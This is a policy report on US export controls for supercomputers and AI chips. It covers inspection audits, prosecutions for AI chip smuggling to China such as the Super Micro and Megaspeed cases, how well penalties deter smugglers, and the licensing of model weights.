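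Cray also lost a sale because of the dispute over safeguards. The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore ordered a second machine for $10 million, and American officials argued for two years over how to prevent its misuse. India gave up waiting in December 1992. By then its engineers had connected as many as 256 small computers to make their own supercomputer, the Param. The latest model was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, and India could use it in its nuclear programme without restrictions. Gary Milhollin, who ran a group opposed to nuclear proliferation, argued that forcing India to build its own machine vindicated the policy. But in 1996 an American company, Digital Equipment, shipped a supercomputer to the same institute, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998).

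### What a safeguard plan required

In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) divide the supercomputer safeguards of that period into "hard" controls, meant to prevent misuse, and "soft" controls, meant to detect it. The hard controls kept people from restricted countries away from the machine, limited who got a password and which programs could run, and banned network connections. The soft controls required staff to inspect the usage logs every day and record how each program ran.

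Even these daily logs gave only a general idea of the work. Goodman and colleagues point out that a log can show who ran a program and for how long, but not what larger problem the program was helping to solve.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out the standard plan that BIS used after April 2006. The buyer signed the plan to get the licence and promised to:

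- use the computer only for activities BIS had approved
- get permission before moving it to another user, upgrading it or letting anyone run programs on it remotely
- keep usage logs for at least two years
- admit American inspectors at short notice, and let them analyse the programs and check the users

The export regulations still required a safeguard plan in late August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces them. BIS could adapt the standard terms for H200 servers in China, where its January 2026 rule gives American officials no specific right to visit. The logs and short-notice inspections would transfer easily, but the limits on remote access would be harder to apply because a cloud provider's business is letting other people run programs on its machines.

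A right to inspect also achieves little if officials rarely use it. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000) is Senate testimony by an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It found that the government made only limited efforts to monitor licence conditions on computers, and relied largely on the companies that had sold the machines to do so.

### The visits Congress ordered

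In 1996 the US government stopped requiring licences for most high-performance computers sold to civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India. The next year exporters sent several machines without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China. Congress responded with a law that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling high-performance computers to these countries. The law also required the department to visit every computer above a certain speed after it arrived.

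GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives the results for computers exported in the law's first year, from November 1997 to November 1998.

| Country | Computers exported | Visits completed | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Saudi Arabia | 8 | 2 | 25% |
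| Twelve others | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| **Total** | **390** | **104** | **27%** |

Officials visited 103 of the 199 computers outside China and had planned or requested most of the remaining visits. The checks started slowly but had not failed, since the law set no deadline.

The Chinese government did not allow visits to check exported computers until it reached an arrangement with the Commerce Department in June 1998, and it refused to apply the arrangement to the 105 computers already shipped. Another 82 arrived later without a Chinese end-user certificate, which the arrangement called for but American rules did not require until early 1999. The department considered it futile to ask to see any of these 187 computers, although the law still required it to visit them.

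The department rated all 104 completed visits favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the terms of the export. One unfinished visit led officials to two computers that a distributor had apparently sold to a military user. The department also warned that it would soon be unable to visit every machine, because more computers would exceed the limit as they got faster and cheaper. GAO replied that the department had no analysis showing when that would happen.

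### Did the visits show how anyone used the machines?

The department instructed officials to check the location, record the serial number, look for upgrades, and ask who had remote access and why. Officials also had to consider whether the security looked too strict for a commercial site, which might suggest secret work.

Johnson told the Senate that visits, as usually conducted, did not verify how a computer was used. Energy Department officials had told GAO that a computer's use was easy to conceal. Inspectors could learn more by examining the data inside the machine, but this would be expensive and intrusive and require expert analysis.

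Officials did not always see the exported item when they checked on it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) examined checks on all kinds of sensitive goods between fiscal years 2000 and 2002. The Commerce Department had approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern and completed 428 checks, or about 6 percent. Its agents rated 62 of those checks favourable without anyone seeing the item, more than one in six of all favourable ratings. In January 2003, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal cameras. All but one of the cameras were with sales staff across the country, and the agents relied on the company's account of how it was using them.

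GAO's staff also visited or interviewed 25 companies that had been checked. Nine said the American officials had not asked about the licence conditions, and only five had a copy of them. More than three-quarters of the agents who answered a survey had no training in electronics, telecommunications or several other fields that together accounted for 89 percent of the checks. BIS has since required exporters to pass on licence conditions in writing, as GAO recommended.

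Checks worked better when inspectors prepared for them. In February 2003, a team of engineers from the Commerce and Defense departments spent a day studying some licensed chipmaking tools, then examined the tools in China and concluded that the company was complying with the license conditions. A similar team could confirm how an operator had set up an AI cluster, but a tenant could start a different job an hour after the team left.

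An unfavourable check had limited consequences. The department put the company on an internal watch list but could still grant it licences. A senior official described an unfavourable check as the opinion of two individuals, and officials told GAO that none of their closed enforcement cases had started from such a check.

### The 2026 audit

More than twenty years later, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found some of the same problems in BIS's checks on goods at risk of reaching Russia or Belarus. BIS carried out 676 of these checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and the auditors reviewed 157 of them.

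| Rating | Checks | Reviewed | Follow-up failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 544 | 25 | No follow-up required |
| Unfavourable | 38 | 38 | 7 had no link to an investigative lead |
| Unverified | 94 | 94 | 15 parties missing from the watch list; 19 more added only after the auditors asked |

The auditors chose 157 of the 676 checks to review, including every check with a bad result but only a few of the others. They found that 111 of the 157 lacked supporting records in the official system, but that share cannot be applied to all 676 because of how the checks were chosen. Staff later produced additional documents for 79 of the 111, but for seven they could not find even the officer's report of the trip.

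Eight specialists chose which shipments to check, largely by searching millions of records by hand. Most did not know about BIS's main guide to priorities or did not use it. One searched shipments up to a year old, while another went back five years. None had carried out a risk assessment for their region. They learned about rule changes, including the October 2022 controls on AI chips, by email. The Inspector General had criticised the selection process in 2020, and BIS had responded with guides that explained only how to enter data.

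**Acting on the results.** BIS took more than a year to add 23 of the unverified parties to its watch list, including one that took 706 days. Another company did not answer officials' request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where its goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended adding it to the Unverified List, which warns exporters about buyers that BIS could not confirm as genuine, but nobody nominated it. These lapses are more serious than the missing paperwork, because a failed check can prevent the next shipment only if the people approving and selling it know about the failure.

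The auditors made six recommendations. BIS agreed to write proper procedures and keep its records in one place, train its staff, select shipments more systematically, and require supervisors to confirm that follow-up had happened. It refused to study the cost of new software because it was already working on some, and the auditors accepted this. It also refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would make officers rush.

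The auditors' argument on that last point is stronger. BIS already sets annual targets for checks, and estimating how many it needs would not force it to adopt a quota. But BIS fairly objected to the auditors' statement that it checks less than 1 percent of exported items, because most American exports are outside its authority and many others, such as farm products, pose little risk.

BIS also said that almost 20 percent of the checks had a bad result, and took this as evidence that the checks were effective. Most of these were the 94 checks that officers could not complete. Officers found signs of a violation in only 38, or about 6 percent of all checks. Neither percentage shows how much smuggling the checks missed, because specialists were trying to pick suspicious shipments.

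### How far does this apply to AI chips?

The failures in record-keeping and follow-up would matter just as much for AI chips, but choosing which sites to inspect should be easier. The goods Russia wants include many ordinary electronic parts, which traders can send onwards in small parcels. AI servers, by contrast, are expensive and heavy, and most end up in buildings with large power supplies. If BIS knows the addresses, its specialists have far fewer places to choose from, and one visit can cover thousands of chips.

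AI servers are harder to count than supercomputers were. In the early 1990s Cray had just over 300 of its main machines installed worldwide, and Goodman and colleagues noted that such small numbers made the machines easy to track. The New Delhi shipment was a single Cray, so an inspector who found it had accounted for everything. At the hypothetical data centre, an inspector could walk past 1,250 servers without noticing that 40 were missing or fake.

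Checking how exported computers are used is even harder. India's weather computer had a specific job and an obvious group of users, but a cloud provider may have hundreds of tenants, none of whom needs to be on site during an inspection.

### How many checks can BIS do?

In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, in ten locations. Two agents based in the United States also travelled to countries the officers did not cover. Together with other American officials, they completed 2,988 checks over the two years, or about 1,500 a year across all kinds of controlled items. Neither the audit nor BIS's reply states how many involved AI chips. Congress has since provided money to hire more officers, so BIS may have more now.

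Grunewald estimates that BIS would need about 70 site inspections a month for every million chips. If there were 5 million chips abroad, that would be 4,200 inspections a year, almost three times as many as BIS carried out for all goods. Even if the 11 officers did all of those checks themselves, they averaged only about 136 each a year. At that rate, BIS would need about 30 extra officers for AI chips alone, and probably more, since a large data centre takes longer to inspect than a typical warehouse.

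The cost looks manageable. At Grunewald's estimate of $2.5 million a year per million chips, the programme would cost $12.5 million, less than 3 percent of the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS in fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald warn that even the full request would not close the gap in BIS's resources, because the agency also has outdated technology. Still, if Congress grants the money, whether BIS inspects AI chips would depend more on its priorities than on its total budget. BIS would also have to find officers with the right technical skills and get them into the buildings that house the chips.

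### Why the host government has to agree

BIS's special agents can make arrests and seize goods in the United States but not abroad. GAO noted in 2004 that they cannot even conduct investigations while abroad to do a check. They need the host government to allow the visit and the company to let them in.

Governments have differed widely in how they treat American checks on exported goods. In the early 2000s, Russia and Hong Kong did not require the United States to tell them about a visit, although some Russian state bodies wanted notice. India kept American officials out of some sites until 2003, but in May of that year it let them into every site they asked to see.

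China's terms were the strictest. Under the June 1998 arrangement, as Johnson described it:

- China did not have to accept an American request.
- A Chinese ministry would carry out any check.
- American diplomats could attend only if China invited them.
- China decided when a check took place, if at all.
- Nobody could check a computer more than six months after it arrived.

Under the 1998 terms, a Chinese buyer that received H200 chips in January could move them in August without any risk of a check. Those terms have probably changed, because the two governments were negotiating a broader arrangement by September 2003. But China was still limiting the number of checks each year at that time.

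Singapore and Malaysia matter more for AI chips than they did for supercomputers, but neither GAO's reviews nor the 2026 audit describes how much access they allow American officers. In Malaysia, the US government has asked local authorities to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Unlike American officers, Malaysian officials can enter a warehouse in Johor under Malaysian law. But BIS then depends on the effort and honesty of another government, which may not want to drive away investment in data centres.

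BIS gained more influence over both countries in November 2026, when it began requiring licences for most advanced chips going there. It can now make a buyer agree to inspections as a condition of the licence.

The best time to get consent to checks is before delivery. India accepted safeguards because it wanted the Cray supercomputer. China kept inspectors away from the 105 computers it already had, and the United States had little left to bargain with except future sales.

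### Could private auditors do the work?

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (March 2026), Aarne and Grunewald proposed using private auditors. As Avellar and Grunewald outline the idea, BIS would accredit independent firms to trace documents, visit data centres and review exporters' checks on their customers. BIS could give these firms secure access to export filings so they would know what to look for. BIS would still run its own investigations and punish violations.

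Private auditors would address the shortage of officers and could bring technical skills that BIS's agents have often lacked. They might also get access more easily, since a buyer could agree to audits in its purchase contract and a host government might object less to a local engineer than to an American official. But the government could still ban the audits, and a local auditor may be afraid to report a company with powerful friends.

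The most serious problem is who pays the auditor. If a data-centre company pays an auditor $3,000 a visit to check 20 sites every month, the contract is worth $720,000 a year. An auditor who reports missing chips could lose it to a competitor that looks less closely. Having the chip seller pay instead would not help much, because the seller also wants to keep the customer. Banning auditors from having a stake in the sale, as BIS does for the laboratory that tests H200s, would not be enough either, because they could still want to keep a client.

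BIS could reduce this conflict by separating the payment from the choice of auditor. Data centres would pay a standard fee into a common fund, and BIS would assign the auditors at random and change them regularly. The auditors would send their findings straight to BIS and earn the same amount whatever they found.

BIS would also need to repeat some of the visits itself. If private auditors made all 4,200 inspections a year and BIS repeated a random 5 percent, its officers would make 210 visits, about a seventh of the checks they did each year in 2022 and 2023. If an auditor filed ten false reports, BIS would have a 40 percent chance of revisiting at least one of those sites. With 50, the chance would be 92 percent. A large firm would probably not risk its accreditation at those odds. A small firm that smugglers had set up to file false reports might, so BIS should revisit a larger share of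 the sites that new auditors have approved.

BIS would have to repeat the visits soon after the originals, before an operator could plausibly say that it had moved the chips. It would also need the host government's permission. If a government admits private auditors but not BIS, BIS could not test the auditors' reports this way and should give those reports less weight when it decides on the next licence.

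## What do recent cases of AI chip diversion show?

Since late 2025, American prosecutors have detailed how they believe people moved large numbers of AI chips to China past sellers, auditors and officials. The best-documented cases involve a smuggling ring based partly in Texas, a group linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The cases differ in legal status. A guilty plea is an admission of the offence, an indictment is an accusation that prosecutors still have to prove, and a place on the Entity List reflects officials' view of a risk.

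### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from Missouri City, Texas, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Officials announced the pleas that December as part of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That is roughly 5,300 chips at about $30,000 each, the price C4ADS found Chinese universities and institutes paying. The total includes attempted exports, so some of the chips may never have reached China, although CyberScoop describes the whole $160 million as sales to Chinese businesses.

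Prosecutors charged two other men, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). Benlin Yuan, a Canadian who ran an IT services company in Virginia, is charged with conspiring to break the export control laws. Fanyue Gong, a Chinese citizen who owned a technology company in New York, is charged with conspiring to smuggle goods. Prosecutors allege that each worked separately with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company.

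The early paperwork in a scheme like this can look ordinary, because a seller needs no export licence to deliver chips to an address in Texas. Prosecutors allege that Gong and others used straw buyers, who told sellers the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. They also allege that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with the label of a nonexistent brand, as EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) recounts.

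Most methods of checking chips after export would have been useless here because they start from a licence that names an end user and an address. Smugglers who never apply for a licence leave officials with no data centre to visit. The checks that could have worked were the seller's questions to its customer and a port inspection, in which an officer would have had to open a box and recognise what was inside. A register that began at the factory would also have helped. If it had listed Hao Global as the last holder of several thousand chips, the company would have struggled to meet a request to send in ten of them within two days.

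The money was easier to trace than the chips. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, and authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, according to The Dallas Express. BIS investigators supplied affidavits, so the known evidence came from a criminal investigation rather than a routine end-use check. When officials announced the case, Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison and was due for sentencing on 18 February 2026.

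### The Super Micro case and the replica servers

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York accused three men of conspiring to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The men are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who was general manager of its Taiwan business; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a Taiwanese broker. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia. Super Micro said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating (The Washington Times, 2026).

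In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team inspected the servers in this case and counted 2,107. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working replicas and that the real machines had already gone to China. If all 2,107 were replicas of eight-chip servers, about 17,000 chips were missing.

The count may have been accurate, but according to prosecutors it failed because the inspectors did not recognise a substitute when they saw one. In the sampling formula, *q* would have been close to zero, so counting every machine did not help. It would have been better to switch on ten randomly chosen servers and check that their chips could produce signed messages, which non-working replicas cannot do. This would take an afternoon, probably less time than the team spent counting.

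The inspectors also worked for the company that sold the servers, and prosecutors now accuse one of its founders of taking part in the scheme. The prosecutors allege that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. Even if that auditor did nothing wrong, being the buyer's guest would have made it harder to report the buyer.

The Commerce Department planned its own inspection for December 2025. Prosecutors say a recording from 18 December, the day before the visit, shows Sun and others swapping serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the officials' questions. If these allegations are true, the group knew when the officials were coming and expected them to check serial numbers against a list. The sticker swap might have defeated that check, but an unannounced visit would have given the group no time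 to prepare. It is unclear whether the officials believed what they saw, but Sun was under indictment three months later.

On 12 November 2026 Sun signed an agreement to plead guilty to four counts and to testify if prosecutors ask. The plea makes the prosecutors' account of Sun's own conduct much more credible. It is weaker evidence against the others, because Sun has a strong incentive to help prosecutors before sentencing in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large.

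Prosecutors widened the case on 8 December 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The new indictment adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, and alleges that the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly placed orders through his own companies to hide the real customers. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the department, as reported in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Officials describe Shao as a fugitive.

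### Three inspections of Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company (ChinaTechNews.com, *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026), and became one of Nvidia's bigger customers (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). American officials had noticed that its imports seemed to exceed the capacity of its disclosed data centres.

Under the headquarters rule, the legality of Megaspeed's purchases depended partly on who controlled the company. American investigators have been looking at both its ownership and possible smuggling.

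The government set out its timeline in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026):

- In 2024 the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversion, and opened an investigation.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.
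- In the same month BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

This visit was better prepared than many of the checks that GAO and the Inspector General criticised. BIS had a reason to choose this company, had requested the seller's records a month earlier, and had local police with it. But the two departments have not published what the agents found. They opened no public case against the company for the next 17 months, which could mean that the agents found little, that the evidence was hard to use in court, or that the investigation was slow.

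Nvidia had also sent its own staff. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that Megaspeed would not let the staff inspect some servers that were still in their boxes. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia was right to treat the refusal as a warning, although the sealed boxes alone proved nothing, since servers do wait in storage before installation. Nvidia could also act at once, whereas the government needed legal grounds.

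Singapore investigated whether anyone had made false declarations when buying servers. The police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had done so. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, and that the government has barred her from returning. The government says she had been one of the company's key controllers. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue. The warning is the clearest official finding in the matter so far, though it is not a conviction. It concerns control of the company, on which American rules relied on the buyer's own account.

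Megaspeed hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The Super Micro case shows why a count alone would not be enough, but a count of every chip would resolve much of the suspicion if the lawyers also compared it with Nvidia's sales records and ran some of the machines. BIS would still need to repeat part of the work because Megaspeed is paying for it.

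Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law. The Straits Times has separately reported that restricted Nvidia chips turned up at Chinese firms linked to Alice Huang, who left Megaspeed in August 2025. Finding a chip at such a firm would show that someone had diverted it. Investigators would have to trace the chip's serial number back through each sale to show that Megaspeed had diverted it.

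### What the Entity List notice establishes

On 23 November 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other businesses in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. This wording covers companies that might divert chips later as well as those that already have. BIS did not state that Megaspeed had diverted any chips, and it did not have to prove diversion to list the company.

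In the 8 December indictment, prosecutors go further and allege actual diversion on Megaspeed's behalf. They have yet to prove this to a jury, and Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants.

Some supporters of a tougher policy doubted that the notice was strong enough. It lacked a footnote that BIS often uses to clarify that a ban also covers foreign-made goods containing American technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether BIS could use the listing to block sales of AI chips, most of which are made outside the United States. According to ChinaTechNews.com, a BIS spokesperson replied that exporting advanced chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever they were made, because existing rules already covered them. The listing mainly affects new purchases and provides no way to recover chips that Megaspeed already has.

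Officials also disagreed about the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that other departments had wanted the listing but that Commerce "had the pen". President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China. The government has reason to be careful, since it has traded export rules for Chinese concessions on rare earths. But if diplomatic concerns can delay a listing, its date may be a poor guide to when officials had enough evidence.

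During those 17 months, Nvidia's own decision was the main public restriction on Megaspeed's purchases. A no-sell list stops a customer from ordering in its own name, but a front company can still order for that customer, which is what prosecutors accuse Shao of doing.

### Jensen Huang's testimony and the seller as inspector

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he publicly acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China, after the company had denied it for years. He said that Nvidia follows the rules but cannot control how chips move through the supply chain.

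Huang's answers about Megaspeed were harder to reconcile. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked about his earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion, he replied, "It was not a lie," and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR reports that he learned of the American investigation in 2024, while The Straits Times reports that he first became aware in 2025 that the company might be diverting chips. Both accounts can be true if he knew of the inquiry but thought the suspicions were wrong. Either way, Nvidia did not stop selling to Megaspeed until at least five months after he learned of the inquiry.

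A seller has reasons to catch smugglers, including the risk of prosecution and of stricter rules, but it also wants to keep its customers. These competing incentives do not show that Nvidia ignored evidence. Its staff reported the boxes, and its lawyer acted. But an outsider cannot tell from Nvidia's earlier assurances whether the company had looked carefully and found nothing, or had not looked very hard.

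In a second case from March 2026, prosecutors accused two Americans and a Hong Kong resident of trying to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia told CRN that the group had failed its checks and received no chips from Nvidia (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Nvidia's new compliance programme should strengthen these checks.

### Charges, findings and convictions

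| Person or company | Accusation or finding | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global | Smuggling and unlawful exports | Pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Benlin Yuan | Conspiracy to break export control law | Charged; case announced December 2025 |
| Fanyue Gong | Conspiracy to smuggle goods | Charged; case announced December 2025 |
| Willy Sun | Four counts in the Super Micro case | Agreed to plead guilty, November 2026 |
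| Wally Liaw | Conspiracy and related counts | Pleaded not guilty; in court May 2027 |
| Steven Chang | Conspiracy and related counts | Charged; at large |
| Sam Shao | Conspiracy to divert servers | Charged December 2026; fugitive |
| Alice Huang | Played down her role at Megaspeed | Police warning in Singapore; insufficient evidence of false-declaration offences |
| Megaspeed | Risk of diversion | On the Entity List; under criminal investigation |

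### How many chips have smugglers diverted?

Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China, and published figures differ by a factor of a thousand because they measure different things. Some are totals from known shipments or court cases, which give a minimum if the accusations are true. Others are estimates of the whole trade, including undetected shipments.

Court cases usually give a dollar value or a number of servers, which the table converts to chips at $30,000 a chip or eight chips a server. Where the dollar value covers whole servers, the true number of chips is probably lower, because the price also includes memory, storage and networking. In one case, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, have indicted nine people and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. In another, a California businessman was indicted for smuggling more than $300 million worth of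 servers (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

| Figure | Basis | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|
| C4ADS, 50 shipments, 2023 to 2025 | Trade records | 450 |
| Keelung case | Indictment | 600 |
| Hsu and Hao Global, October 2024 to May 2025 | Guilty pleas; includes attempts | 5,300 |
| California case | Indictment | Up to 10,000 |
| CNAS, all smuggling in 2024 | Estimate of the whole trade | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; median 140,000 |
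| Estimate cited by Tavenner, 2024 and 2025 | Estimate of the whole trade | More than 450,000 |

The two estimates of total smuggling are compatible. If smugglers took about 140,000 chips in 2024, a two-year total of 450,000 implies about 310,000 in 2025. That is a steep rise, but Nvidia's legal sales were also growing fast. The width of the CNAS range is more informative than its median. CNAS had to start from the deals that reporters and officials had already found and judge how many others had escaped notice. The total is five times the known number if one smuggled chip in five is discovered, but fifty times if only one in fifty is, and it is hard to tell from the known cases which rate is right.

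Officials compared Megaspeed's chip purchases with the capacity of its data centres. The same comparison for a whole region would give only an upper limit on diversion, because some of the unaccounted-for chips may be in storage or in a building that nobody has found.

The Justice and Commerce departments count 17 people charged in six investigations by mid-November 2026, over chips worth "billions of dollars". If the chips were worth $3 billion, there would be about 100,000 of them, or 22 percent of the estimated 450,000. If so, criminal investigators have found a far larger share of the trade than C4ADS did with trade records. But the figure rests on accusations, and a single large case could account for most of it.

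**Detected cases are a biased sample.** American agents can search a warehouse in Houston or arrest a company owner in Virginia, so their cases tend to involve Americans or American territory. A reseller in Malaysia who sells spare stock to a Chinese buyer for cash may leave no evidence for them to find. Large schemes are also easier to detect because they involve more people who might talk and more money that has to pass through banks. Court records therefore do not show how common fake labels or replica servers are among smugglers.

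For the same reason, we can't tell from these cases how often inspections fail. The record includes neither replicas that fooled everyone nor managers who decided against selling chips because an inspector might come.

The wider set of prosecutions shows at least that a plausible buyer is easy to invent. EconoTimes describes a case in Tampa in which the declared buyer of the chips was an estate agency that, according to prosecutors, had never completed a property deal. In a Los Angeles case, exporters labelled shipments for Malaysia or Singapore, which prosecutors said did not need a licence at the time, and the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left. A seller could have caught the Tampa scheme by asking why an estate agency wanted AI chips. To catch the Los Angeles scheme, someone would have had to check that the goods arrived in the declared country and stayed there, which no rule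 then required.

### Do the penalties deter smugglers?

The possible sentences are severe. In the Super Micro case, conspiring to violate the main export control statute carries up to 20 years in prison, and the smuggling and fraud charges carry up to 10. Hao Global faces a fine of up to twice its gross gain. Some penalties are still to come, and those imposed so far are smaller. They consist of the seizures in Operation Gatekeeper and, for Sun, home detention and two frozen bank accounts. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five prosecutions, some of which have ended in judgments. In one prosecution, a judge excluded key evidence.

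The U.S. Department of Justice and the Commerce Department call their record "extremely strong". They say Commerce has raised monetary penalties in export control cases eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. That figure covers all export controls, and the departments give neither the totals nor the share that came from AI chips. A few large settlements with companies that sold other technology could produce the same increase.

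Whether a fine deters smuggling depends on the chance of conviction. Suppose a smuggler would gain $10 million if not convicted, but would forfeit that gain and pay a $20 million fine if convicted. Smuggling then breaks even on average if the chance of conviction is one in three. If prosecutors have found about 22 percent of the smuggled chips, and some of the people they charge never face trial, the fine alone would leave smuggling profitable on average.

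The threat of prison can deter people within reach of American courts. An American executive with a family and a pension may refuse a deal with a 5 percent chance of a ten-year sentence, however much it pays. Agreements like Sun's add to the risk, because every partner in a scheme can reduce their own sentence by testifying against the others. Established server makers and distributors have even more to lose, including their access to Nvidia's chips, and they handle most of the chips at some point.

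The threat is much weaker for people who stay abroad. Chang and Shao are both at large, and the Chinese companies that paid for the servers are out of reach. If a scheme fails, they mainly lose the hardware and have to find a new middleman. The delay also helps them. Sun's sentencing is due almost 21 months after the group allegedly tried to deceive inspectors, and a server that reached China in 2025 will have done much of its useful work by then.

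Prices would be a better test of deterrence than the number of defendants. If middlemen feared arrest, they would charge Chinese buyers well above the normal price. The $30,000 a chip in C4ADS's records is within the ordinary range for advanced chips, which suggests that the risk added little to the price. Those records end in 2025, before most of the arrests. If smuggled chips now cost two or three times as much as legal ones, enforcement is having some effect, even if large shipments still get through.

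## Can a developer keep control of model weights held abroad?

Investigators can follow the heavy equipment and large payments that chip smugglers have to move, but someone who copies a model's weights may leave no such trail. A developer's control therefore depends mostly on where it puts the weights and what it lets other people do with them. From January 2025 to November 2026, American regulations also required a licence for the most advanced weights, but the government never enforced the requirement.

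### The export category for closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the requirement in its AI Diffusion Rule and gave the weights their own number, 4E091, in its list of controlled items. BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's basic design, and rivals can work out much of the supporting code.

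According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the category covered "closed" (unpublished) weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The hypothetical data centre's 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would need about 290 days to do that many. The law firm estimated that the threshold was roughly double the number used to train the most advanced models at the time, so no existing model needed a licence.

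A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. By default, BIS would have denied applications for recipients based outside the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based in the United States or a partner could have received weights without a licence, even at sites elsewhere, if the site met BIS's security rules and was not in Macau or an embargoed country. The rule would also have covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on controlled chips.

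Openly published weights fell outside the category. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) stated that its security guidelines for data centres did not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights. A licence has little use once anyone can download a model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that developers who publish weights can't take back access or see what users do with them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should still include free-speech protections.

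Published models also affected which closed models needed a licence. A closed model was exempt if its training took less computing than a developer would need to match the best published model, so the threshold would have risen as published models improved. A company that built a closed model on a published one needed a licence only if its own training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. If the published model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the company added 4 × 10²⁵, the addition would be about 17 percent of the total, and the company could export the result without a licence.

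These exemptions let a developer publish its weights without permission for anyone in the world to download, even though it needed permission to send them to a single bank in Brazil.

In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the unenforced rule was still legally in effect and that BIS should have submitted its non-enforcement announcement to Congress. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed 4E091, leaving American law with no licence category for closed weights. BIS can still tell a company in writing that it needs a licence for a particular model.

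### Who can copy, change or withdraw a model?

Suppose a bank in Singapore wants to use an American model to review its customers' records. The simplest arrangement is for the developer to keep the weights in the United States and let the bank send its questions over the internet. But the bank may not want to send those records abroad, or its regulator may forbid it. BIS accepted in 2025 that American developers might need to store models in other countries to serve customers there well.

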